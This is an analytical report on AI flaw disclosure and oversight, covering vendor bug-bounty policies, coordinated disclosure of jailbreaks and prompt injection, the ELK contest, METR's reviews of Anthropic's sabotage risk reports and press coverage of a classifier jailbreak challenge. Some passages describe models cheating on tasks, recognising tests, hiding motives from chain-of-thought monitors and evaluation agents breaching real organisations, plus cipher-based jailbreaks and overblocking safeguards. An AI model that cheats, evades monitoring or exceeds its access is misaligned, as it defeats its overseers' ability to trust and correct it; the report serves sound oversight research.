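European rules focus more on developers' duties than on outsiders' rights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their adversarial testing for regulators, whether staff or outsiders do it. This requirement doesn't give outsiders a right to run tests. The Act also includes a duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published recommendations on coordinated disclosure in 2022, and HackerOne says its safe harbour for traditional security research follows them.

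In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, so the owner's permission matters there too. The Ministry of Defence offers a safe harbour to people who report flaws in its systems. That promise doesn't cover commercial chatbots, so people who test them still depend on the developer's terms.

### A survey of 264 AI vendors

Most companies that sell AI products are much smaller than OpenAI or Google. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 of them handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, then searched company websites, bounty platforms and the standard files where websites list security contacts.

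They found 168 policies and divided the text of each into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI, they coded 422 passages in more detail. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and reached an agreement score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Of the vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports under a published policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The study could not cover the terms of private programmes, so some vendors may accept more than their public policies suggest. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy did not mention AI.

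The vendors that did mention AI flaws disagreed about which ones they would accept:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accepted it | Policies that excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying or stealing a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accepted reports of flaws that would also count as security failures in ordinary software, but they were much less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason is weak when the answer could help the user harm other people. The second resembles OpenAI's argument that such problems have no direct fix.

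Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 319 publicly reported incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably exaggerates the share of newsworthy problems. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that people who notice these harms often have nowhere to report them.

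Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the 264 vendors published one. The study counted any safe harbour clause, even if it didn't cover tests of a model's behaviour, so the share that protects AI safety research is probably lower.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure usually goes as follows:

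1. The researcher confirms the flaw with as little intrusion as possible and records how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher finds the right contact and sends a private report.
3. The company acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date, often 90 days after the report.
5. The company repairs the flaw. If other companies' products have it too, a coordinating body such as CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, can pass the information on.
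6. The researcher publishes, and users can check whether they have the repaired version.

The deadline gives the company a reason to act, and the delay protects users while it does. Both depend on whether the company can repair the flaw within a few months, which is often realistic for software but less so for an AI model.

### Flaws that spread across companies

Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition showed that the same attack can work on AI models that different companies built separately. Such an attack can affect many companies, as a flaw in shared code can, and a researcher who finds one may have to contact a dozen developers, each with its own form and rules.

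Agreeing on a publication date is also harder when an attack affects several companies. Suppose an attack works on five companies' models and each company has an 80% chance of blocking it within 90 days. If those chances are independent, all five will meet the deadline only about 33% of the time. Publishing on day 90 would usually expose at least one company's users, but waiting for the slowest company could delay publication indefinitely.

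Researchers have been trying to build a shared system for such reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, called for standard report forms and better ways to pass reports to everyone affected. It also urged developers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations that its AI safe harbour follows.

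Longpre, Zhu and colleagues then built a reporting system, described in *FLARE-AI* (2026). Before building it, they compared 12 existing systems run by AI companies, government agencies and public databases of AI incidents. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, and the research organisation MITRE's had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. They found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

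The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who submit reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. The resulting form has only six required fields. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether a malicious person could use it, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. The system doesn't store the reports centrally.

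Security researchers tried early versions of the reporting system by submitting real flaws they had found, and the team fixed problems with the system, such as confusing terms. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in its development, so they are more likely to read the reports, but receiving a report doesn't oblige a company to act on it.

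Wider sharing also increases the risk of a leak. If 12 organisations receive details of an unrepaired flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, there is about an 11% chance that at least one will. For a dangerous jailbreak, it may be safer to tell every affected developer that the flaw exists and give the full method only to those that need it to build a defence.

### Flaws without a patch and details too dangerous to publish

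Researchers usually delay publishing a flaw to give the company time to fix it. That reason disappears if the company has no way to fix it. Publishing the method would help attackers, but staying silent would leave customers unaware of a weakness that could last for years. A reasonable compromise is for the researcher to publish on the planned date and disclose only which models are affected, how serious the problem is and what customers can do to protect themselves. Without the method, other researchers would find it harder to check the claim, so someone other than the developer should confirm it.

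If the company adds a defence, a reworded version of the jailbreak may still get past it, so the company could ask the researcher to try again before publication.

The evidence of some AI flaws is itself dangerous. A person who reports a leak of customer data can hide the names, but a detailed answer about a biological weapon may be dangerous no matter who reads it. Researchers can reduce the risk by sending the full answer only through a secure channel and leaving it out of publications.

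A tester who possesses or submits child sexual abuse material as evidence may be committing a crime. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that few existing reporting systems gave guidance about this. On their own form, reporters first state whether the report involves such material. If it does, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report.

### The case for and against confidentiality agreements

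Companies that run private bounties often require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, which can last much longer than a 90-day delay. The best argument for these agreements is that a working jailbreak for biological weapons is never safe to publish if similar attacks would work on other models. Confidentiality also protects the test, because if the forbidden questions became public, developers could train their models to refuse those exact questions, and later results would be weak evidence of how the models handle other dangerous requests.

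Confidentiality agreements can also give testers better access. A company is more likely to share an unreleased model, or one with fewer safeguards, with people who have promised not to discuss it. Without that promise, the company might have only its own employees test the model, and the public would learn no more than it does under an agreement.

On the other hand, a permanent agreement removes the pressure of a deadline. If the company ignores a report or wrongly rejects it, the researcher can't ask anyone else to look at the evidence. The agreement may also prevent the researcher from warning other developers whose models have the same flaw, which is especially harmful because attacks transfer so easily between models.

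Confidentiality also puts off people who want to publish, as it did Felten's team. Because the company controls which results come out, its claim that nobody broke its safeguard is weak evidence if the participants are not free to contradict it.

These arguments support some secrecy, but they don't justify banning participants from saying anything. An agreement could keep attack methods, harmful answers and unused test questions secret indefinitely while letting participants discuss the number of successful attacks and any disputes after 90 days. The company would lose some control over its publicity, but users would be no less safe.

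### What a test may touch

A company can authorise tests only of systems it controls. AI products often combine one company's model with another's software and connect to websites that belong to neither, so a tester can easily stray into a system the company doesn't control without noticing. Hacktron, for example, got into OpenAI through another company's forum software. A safe harbour has the same limit. HackerOne's statement commits the company to support a researcher whom a third party sues, but it can't prevent the lawsuit.

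Application vendors can reduce the confusion by naming the models they use. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors forward reports about those models to the developers or direct researchers to the developers' policies. Otherwise, a person who finds a flaw in a shopping assistant may report it to a retailer that can't change the underlying model.

Under the rules that Longpre and colleagues proposed, a researcher who comes across other people's data should stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. But an AI model may have invented the data, and the company may need the exact output and the time of the session to find out, as the disputes over apparent leaks from ChatGPT showed. The researcher should therefore include both in the report before deleting anything.

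The safest arrangement is to isolate the test from real systems, as Gray Swan did with simulated tools in its Agent Red Teaming Challenge. Isolation makes a test less realistic, but it lets testers try attacks that would be irresponsible to allow on a live service.

Attackers now use AI agents, which may take actions their users never planned. The Arena requires a human to drive each agent. This keeps a person responsible and able to intervene, though an agent can act faster than its user can read. Technical limits on which systems the agent can reach are more reliable than supervision alone, and using both works best.

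Companies have failed to isolate their own tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The same month, OpenAI found that agents in one of its security evaluations had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of these organisations had agreed to take part, and the developers could not consent for them. An outside tester who gives an agent open access to the Internet runs the same risk, and a safe harbour from the model's developer would not protect the tester from claims by anyone the agent harmed.

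## Inviting criticism of written safety proposals

Someone who defeats a classifier can show the answer that the model should have refused, and others can score it against a checklist. No such test exists for a written argument that an AI system is safe. A critic may find a missing step, weak evidence or a wrong number, and the author may reply that the conclusion still holds. The author often also decides who is right.

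A successful criticism of a written safety proposal often shows only that the author hasn't yet given good reasons for the conclusion, which may well still be true. Even a well-designed call for criticism, such as the Twofish contest that Schneier considered fair, depends on someone's judgement.

### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to say truthfully what it knows. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, explained the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's traps, and the owners want to train it to tell them whether a robber has taken the diamond.

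The owners train the AI by rewarding correct answers, but they can only reward what they believe to be correct. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. An AI that has learned to tell the truth will say that the diamond is gone, while one that has learned to predict what people believe will say it is still there. Training may not favour the truthful one because, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, both kinds of AI get full marks even if the owners make no mistakes in their training answers.

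The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the contest as a game. An entrant proposed a training method, and a "breaker" tried to describe a possible case where the trained AI would give a clearly wrong answer even though it knew the right one. To make these cases precise, ARC often imagined the AI and the human each understanding the world through a Bayes net, a network of facts linked by probabilities. A truthful AI has to translate from its own network into the human's. The AI that ARC feared would instead work out what a human would conclude from the camera picture.

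ARC published a list of counterexamples that every new proposal had to survive. The proposals in the table's left column are simple illustrations, and the replies come from ARC's list.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise slow answers, because imitating a person takes extra work | Translating the AI's knowledge may take far more computation than imitating a person, so the penalty favours the imitator |
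| Train the AI on cases where people caught the robber tampering with the camera | Tampering that people can't detect may have nothing recognisable in common with the kind they catch |
| Have the AI carry out more checks on the vault afterwards | The robber may have replaced everything the sensors report with a simulation, so no further check reveals anything |

Entrants could win a prize without solving the whole problem. ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that it could break only with a new counterexample, and $50,000 for one it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also argue that a listed situation was impossible. When several people sent similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample that later entrants also had to address.

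In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC later announced that it had received 197 proposals over the whole contest. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, a lower rate than in the first round. The growing list of counterexamples may have made winning harder, or the later entrants may have been less experienced.

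Since ARC paid nobody more than $20,000, it presumably found no proposal that deserved the top prize. ARC had said beforehand that better training data alone would probably not be enough and that a solution would require looking inside the model. The outcome is only weak evidence for that view, because entrants had about six weeks and the contest was partly meant for newcomers. ARC said a major purpose of the prize was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it also paid for some ideas it already knew.

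ARC both tried to break the proposals and decided who had won, and it warned that it would award prizes at its discretion under rules that "aren't fully precise". This is less worrying than a company judging attacks on its own product, because ARC wanted a solution and stood to gain from a good entry. It also planned to publish summaries of the proposals with their counterexamples, and entrants were free to publish their own ideas. Readers could then examine ARC's reasons for rejecting a proposal, which they cannot do when a company running a private bounty rejects a jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement.

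### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic began writing *risk reports*, in which it argues from evidence about its models and safeguards that the risk of a catastrophe is low. The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning actions an AI takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic itself chose the outside reviewer, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to review the report as a trial of a possible future accountability process (Anthropic, 2025). METR has since reviewed two more of the company's arguments.

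| Subject and date of review | METR's main objection | METR's view of the conclusion | Issues METR dropped after revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | The model might hide bad motives without ever writing them down | Agreed | The list fell from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The model might recognise tests, and the limits of its abilities were unclear | Agreed | 2 significant and 6 minor |
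| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | A small staff survey could not support the conclusion | Agreed, but because of other evidence | 1 significant and 1 minor, in anticipation of a correction |

METR saw much more than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted text, a critical review by its own staff and sample data from its tests. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions about how it had trained the model. METR wanted to compare these answers with what employees knew, but it had managed to interview only one when it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's.

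METR also assessed the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public versions. In 2025 these covered topics such as how the company filters training data, and METR considered the cuts reasonable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, but it also thought none of the five would have greatly improved the public's understanding of the risk.

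The public couldn't see more than just the redacted text. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that a test of the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed was flawed and had probably overstated that ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

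### Where METR disagreed

Anthropic argued that it had tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous goals and found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. METR said it was "uncertain" about the second claim. A model that recognises an artificial scenario may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. METR also knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On its own tasks, METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, although it had searched for cheating differently for the two models.

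The dispute over automated research shows even more clearly how an argument can fail without its conclusion being wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as "very low". The company's standard tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so it relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

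METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and the company could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, which falls far short of showing that the risk is very low.

Five employees had initially given other answers. Three thought the model would probably reach the threshold, and two thought it already had. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. But nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been too sceptical, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. One of the five never directly answered the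 question again, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own evaluations and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research.

Some of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR also said it would have been less confident in its conclusions about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who relies on what happened after release can reasonably conclude that the model is safe, but this doesn't show that the company had good enough reasons to release it. To test those reasons, a company would need to get the review before release, or ask the reviewer to judge only the evidence available at the time.

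### What Anthropic changed

The most useful result of the 2025 review came when METR asked for details about Anthropic's claim that its training put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that people monitor. After METR's request, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later disclosed more about the problem.

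Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, say the drafting and reviews led the company to substantially revise its account of the threats. The company also changed how it trains models to make their reasoning easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers but did not endorse every concern, and they published without waiting for consensus. They don't specify in their announcement which concerns they rejected, so readers can't compare METR's reasons with Anthropic's on those points.

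The revisions in 2026 were smaller. METR's first review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report raised eight significant issues, and Anthropic's changes removed two of them. The disagreement about whether the model recognises tests remained. To show readers the effect of the changes, METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and the revised report, and recommended the review of the original. Publishing both is better than publishing only a final review, which can make a report seem to have needed little correction.

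None of the three reviews led Anthropic to change its overall rating of a risk. METR agreed with each rating, so this isn't evidence that the company ignores criticism. But it also means nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if its chosen reviewer concluded that a risk was higher than the company claimed.

### The power to stop publication

Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before METR published it. In 2025 Anthropic asked for no changes, and in 2026 METR reworded one minor point about the model's training. Anthropic could also have vetoed the reviews entirely. METR described this veto power as a feature of the trial stage and said it wanted to limit future checks to redactions.

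The veto makes a favourable review weaker evidence, since readers might never have seen an unfavourable one. An invitation to criticise is a credible signal only if the company can't quietly suppress a critical review. Anthropic made suppression harder by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have asked why if a review had failed to appear.

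METR obtained better terms for a 2026 study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) adds that, except where it says otherwise, no company withheld information important to METR's conclusions from the public version, though readers still have to trust METR on this.

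The choice of reviewer remains a weakness. METR needs access to unreleased models and confidential documents, and a company can give that access to someone else next time. These reviews show no sign that this softened METR's criticism, but a reviewer chosen by an independent body would remove the doubt. Anthropic has such an arrangement on paper. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can demand an outside review of a risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) urged the Trust to request a review next time.

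Webull reports that Anthropic's updated policy requires the company to disclose any redactions and lets it divide the unredacted material among several reviewers. The company could then bring in specialists, which would help because METR said it lacked the expertise to judge research automation in fields such as biology. But if each reviewer sees only one part, nobody outside the company can check whether the parts support the overall conclusion.

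### Making a call for comments credible

Readers can judge a call for criticism by what the organiser publishes afterwards. When people send comments by email, as Anthropic asked them to do for its draft jailbreak severity scale, only the company sees all the comments unless it publishes them. A company could publish every substantial criticism with a written reply, leaving out only dangerous or confidential details. It should also record each claim it has changed and who prompted the change.

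Anthropic has kept part of such a record. Three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company added a changelog. One important entry clarified that it had red-teamed a key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. The changelog doesn't record whether an outsider noticed the problem, so it is evidence that the company corrects its text but not that it listens to critics.

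Public calls for comment may favour confident and well-connected people. Someone who doubts their own understanding may not write, and an author may read a known expert's email more carefully than a stranger's. Through personal contacts, several METR staff commented informally on drafts of Anthropic's pilot report before the official review began. ARC's contest may have had a similar bias, since it rewarded people who could reason the way ARC did.

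ARC tried to counter this by inviting "dumb" questions and answering them in public. It also offered feedback on rough outlines, so people could find out whether their ideas were promising before spending weeks on a proposal. Organisers could go further by hiding names from the judges and paying for small corrections as well as new theories.

A more general reply is that anyone can check a good criticism, whoever wrote it, which is true when the evidence is public. Anthropic had published that five employees first gave different answers to its survey, so any careful reader could have questioned the summary. MCNAIR (2026) similarly used published information to question how Anthropic assesses the risk of chemical and biological weapons from Claude Mythos 5.1, and called for independent assessments. But only someone with access to the company's private correspondence could have discovered that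 one of the five never answered the question again. Open calls can give outsiders a fair hearing on an argument's logic, but outsiders can check unpublished evidence only if the company gives them access.

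## How announcements reach the press and the public

Most people learn about AI safeguards from news reports, which are usually based on the developer's own announcement. When Anthropic launched its Constitutional Classifiers on 3 February 2025, for example, it published a paper, a blog post and a public demo together. It updated the post after people beat the demo.

### What Anthropic published

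The announcement covered two versions of the safeguard. The prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack in the private bounty but refused too many harmless questions. The improved version refused far fewer, but Anthropic had so far reported only automated tests of it, so neither version had been shown both to withstand human attackers and to refuse few harmless questions.

Anthropic explained the prototype's problem in the first paragraph of its post. It also warned that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak and recommended using other defences alongside them.

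The abstract of Anthropic's paper is less clear. It gives the 3,000 hours for an "early" system and a 0.38% increase in refusals for "enhanced classifiers", without mentioning that the early system refused much more often. A footnote in the introduction does mention this, but a hurried reporter could easily attribute both results to the same system.

### What the launch coverage kept and lost

Several outlets combined the claims about human attacks and refusals. The newsletter Data Points, in *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*, reported that the system had withstood thousands of hours of human attack with minimal increases in refusals. VentureBeat reported the bounty in detail but left out the prototype's high refusal rate. Techzine's *Anthropic challenges users to jailbreak AI model*, MediaPost's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier Challenges 'Jailbreaking'*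 and Heise's *Anthropic: users to put jailbreak protection for AI chatbot to the test* (2025) did the same.

Three articles mentioned that the system refused harmless questions. One was an MIT Technology Review article that SecurityInfoWatch republished as *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025). In it, Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had taken part in the bounty, said the system often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry. The other two were by The Decoder (2025) and the security firm JikGuard. JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system* (2025) quoted Anthropic's description of the problem.

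TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* mentioned "impractically high refusal rates" but attributed them to the prompts people had submitted, which makes little sense. A reader could not have worked out from the article that the safeguard had been blocking ordinary users' questions.

| Article | Hours of attack | Result of automated test | $15,000 prize | Prototype refused too much |
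|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityInfoWatch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| JikGuard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VentureBeat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Techzine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| MediaPost | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TechRadar | No | Miscalculated | No | Garbled |

The facts that survived retelling best all included a number. Anthropic's post gave no figure for the prototype's refusals, although the paper estimated that the prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A sentence such as "nobody fully broke a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic" would have been harder to shorten misleadingly.

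Press reports can also get numbers wrong. TechRadar reported an "81.6% reduction" in successful jailbreaks, apparently by subtracting 4.4 from 86. The success rate fell by 81.6 percentage points, which is a reduction of about 95% from the original 86%, so the error made the safeguard look less effective than it was in the test.

Anthropic has used the 95% figure for two different measures. At launch, it wrote that the guarded model refused over 95% of all the test prompts, including the 14% that Claude would have refused without the classifiers. In its January 2026 post on the next generation, it wrote that the first classifiers had blocked 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Both statements are true, since the first figure is 95.6% and the second is 94.9%.

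The increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points is hard to judge without the starting rate. Of the eight outlets, only Heise gave a figure from which to calculate it, reporting that the guarded model refused just under 1.5% of valid requests. The unguarded model therefore refused about 1.1%, so the classifiers raised refusals by roughly a third. With a sample of 5,000 conversations, Anthropic could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

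SecurityInfoWatch, Techzine and Heise made a more serious error about the bounty. They all said that nobody had got answers to more than five of the ten questions. Five was the highest score for any single bounty report under the stricter of Anthropic's two marking standards. Under the looser one, nine reports passed on more than six questions. Leaving out the standard made the safeguard look considerably stronger.

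The word "universal" was also easy to misunderstand. The Decoder wrote that nobody had managed to bypass all the safety measures, and JikGuard wrote that Anthropic counted a breach only if the model answered all ten questions in detail. Both describe the rule fairly, but a reader could conclude that the attackers had got nothing. According to the paper, they extracted some harmful information, and Anthropic paid them $95,000 for partial successes, which none of the eight articles mentions.

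Headlines overstated the announcements the most. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* suggests that Anthropic's products already had the protection. At the time, the company was still planning to deploy it, and the demo covered only one model and questions about chemical weapons.

### After someone passed all eight levels

On 9 February Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that someone had passed all eight levels of the demo, but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The Decoder added an update to the top of its launch article. The update said first that someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms" protecting Anthropic's model, then gave Leike's qualification.

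The qualification was soon out of date, because Anthropic announced on 13 February that one of the four successful jailbreaks was universal. The Decoder's updated article still says that nobody has found one. Of the eight launch articles, only The Decoder's reports any success against the demo, though the other outlets may have covered the successes in separate articles.

Leike put the effort at about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours. These match the figures Anthropic later published for the 339 people who had passed at least one level. In its main text, Anthropic described those 339 as the people "attempting to jailbreak our system". It put the totals for all 13,960 users, including more than 800,000 chats, in a footnote.

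HackerOne repeated the figure of 339 in its own account but left out the footnote. Four successful entries from 339 people is a rate of 1.2%, but from 13,960 it is 0.03%. Anyone who reports only the 339 should describe them as people who passed a level, because readers would otherwise assume nobody else had tried.

Anthropic's post ends with a change log of four entries: the new prizes on 5 February, the end of the demo on 10 February, the results on 13 February and the winners' names on 18 February. Each adds information, and none corrects an earlier statement. The log shows when Anthropic disclosed each fact, but people who read about the launch elsewhere and never checked the post won't see it.

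Anthropic's 2026 post adds to the confusion by apparently crediting the demo's universal jailbreak to a bug bounty. The launch coverage had correctly reported that a bounty produced no universal jailbreak. A reader of both accounts would need to know that the bounty and the demo were separate events to see that the accounts don't conflict.

### Evidence from health news

Researchers have studied how health claims change between scientific papers and the news in much more detail than a single case allows. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories about the same research.

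They looked for three kinds of exaggeration, meaning claims that went beyond the journal article:

| Exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that contained it, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

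Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the release. The study also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. But it was observational, so it can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate some findings in the same way.

Adams and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with 312 press releases. They suggested changes to some, such as a headline that matched the strength of the evidence or a plain statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Press offices did not always adopt the suggestions, which weakened the randomised comparison. News stories followed the wording of the releases much more clearly when the team compared the releases as published, but that comparison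 was no longer fully random. The researchers found no sign that the more careful releases received less coverage.

These studies concern health and apply only partly to AI. University press officers write about journal articles that have usually passed peer review, and their universities rarely sell the product being studied. Anthropic was announcing a paper that had not been peer reviewed, about a safeguard for its own product. It therefore had a stronger reason to exaggerate, and reporters had fewer independent checks.

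Anthropic's post did include the most important caveat, but more than half of the eight articles still omitted or garbled it. A limitation probably has to be in the announcement to reach readers, but this case suggests that including it isn't enough. Still, Adams and colleagues' results give companies little reason to fear that a more careful announcement will be ignored.

### Embargoes, exclusives and same-day release

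Reporters under an *embargo* receive material early and promise not to publish it before a set time. SecurityInfoWatch's article is dated the day of the launch but includes comments from researchers in the United States, Australia and Germany and an interview with Mrinank Sharma, who led the work at Anthropic. The reporter had probably seen the material in advance, although the article doesn't mention an embargo.

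Having time to call outside experts clearly improved that article. Robey supplied the example of overblocking, and Yuekang Li of the University of New South Wales predicted that users could get past the filter with encrypted text. Ciphers and other encodings were later among the most successful methods in the demo. But under an embargo, the company decides who gets the extra time, and reporters without early access have to write from the announcement or fall behind.

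A company can offer an *exclusive*, which gives one outlet the story first, as Gray Swan did with Fortune when it relaunched its contest. That outlet's reporter may have time to ask better questions, but the outlet also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Rival reporters, who might have been more critical, cover the story only after the first version has spread.

Releasing the paper on the same day as the announcement lets experts check the claims immediately. Within hours, Willison (2025) criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks. But most reporters can't read a long technical paper before a same-day deadline, so they depend on the abstract and the company's post. A company could help them by sending a one-page summary stating which version each test covered, what counted as success and how many people took part.

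A public demo gives reporters something to check for themselves, but it can also produce false reports of success. VentureBeat reported on launch day that a fault in the interface of Anthropic's demo had let people, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, advance without jailbreaking the model. That same day, a commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic Makes 'Jailbreak' Advance To Stop AI Models Producing Harmful Results* (2025) wrote that Pliny had posted a successful jailbreak, possibly because of the same fault. Organisers of public demos therefore need to be able to confirm or reject such claims quickly.

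Publishing limits alongside the results also had mixed success. Six of the eight articles repeated the general warning that some jailbreaks might still succeed, but only three explained the prototype's refusals. A general warning does the company little harm, because readers already expect that no defence is perfect. Sharma told MIT Technology Review that the system was not "bulletproof", and that the aim was to make an attack take enough effort to deter people. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, later repeated the quotation but didn't mention the demo.

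### Whether the publicity changes trust

Techzine reported that Anthropic was "now so confident" in the classifiers that it allowed public testing. An invitation to attack a tool is supposed to signal that kind of confidence, but Anthropic had said its reason was to find weaknesses before deployment.

Other coverage linked the move to commercial interests. Slashdot's excerpt from a news report said that Anthropic was in talks to raise $2 billion, and that defences of this kind "could help" AI companies avoid regulatory scrutiny and win business customers. MediaPost, which covers advertising and media, gave many of the same details but wrote that the move was partly "aimed at" avoiding regulation, gaining investment and convincing advertisers. It presented possible benefits as motives, without new evidence of what Anthropic intended.

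Neither kind of article measures trust. The comments under Slashdot's excerpt were mostly sceptical, but people who comment on a technology forum are not typical customers or voters. Investors were already discussing the price before the launch, so it can't show what the launch was worth to them.

In three randomised trials, Boutron and colleagues (2019) gave people news stories about drug studies, either with a favourable slant or with the slant removed. Those who read the slanted versions were more likely to believe that the treatment would help. A similar experiment could show one group an article about an AI bounty's launch and another group the same article with the later successes and the number of participants added. The difference in trust between the groups would show how much the missing facts affect readers. Researchers would also need a third group that read about the safeguard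 without any mention of a bounty, to measure the effect of the invitation itself.

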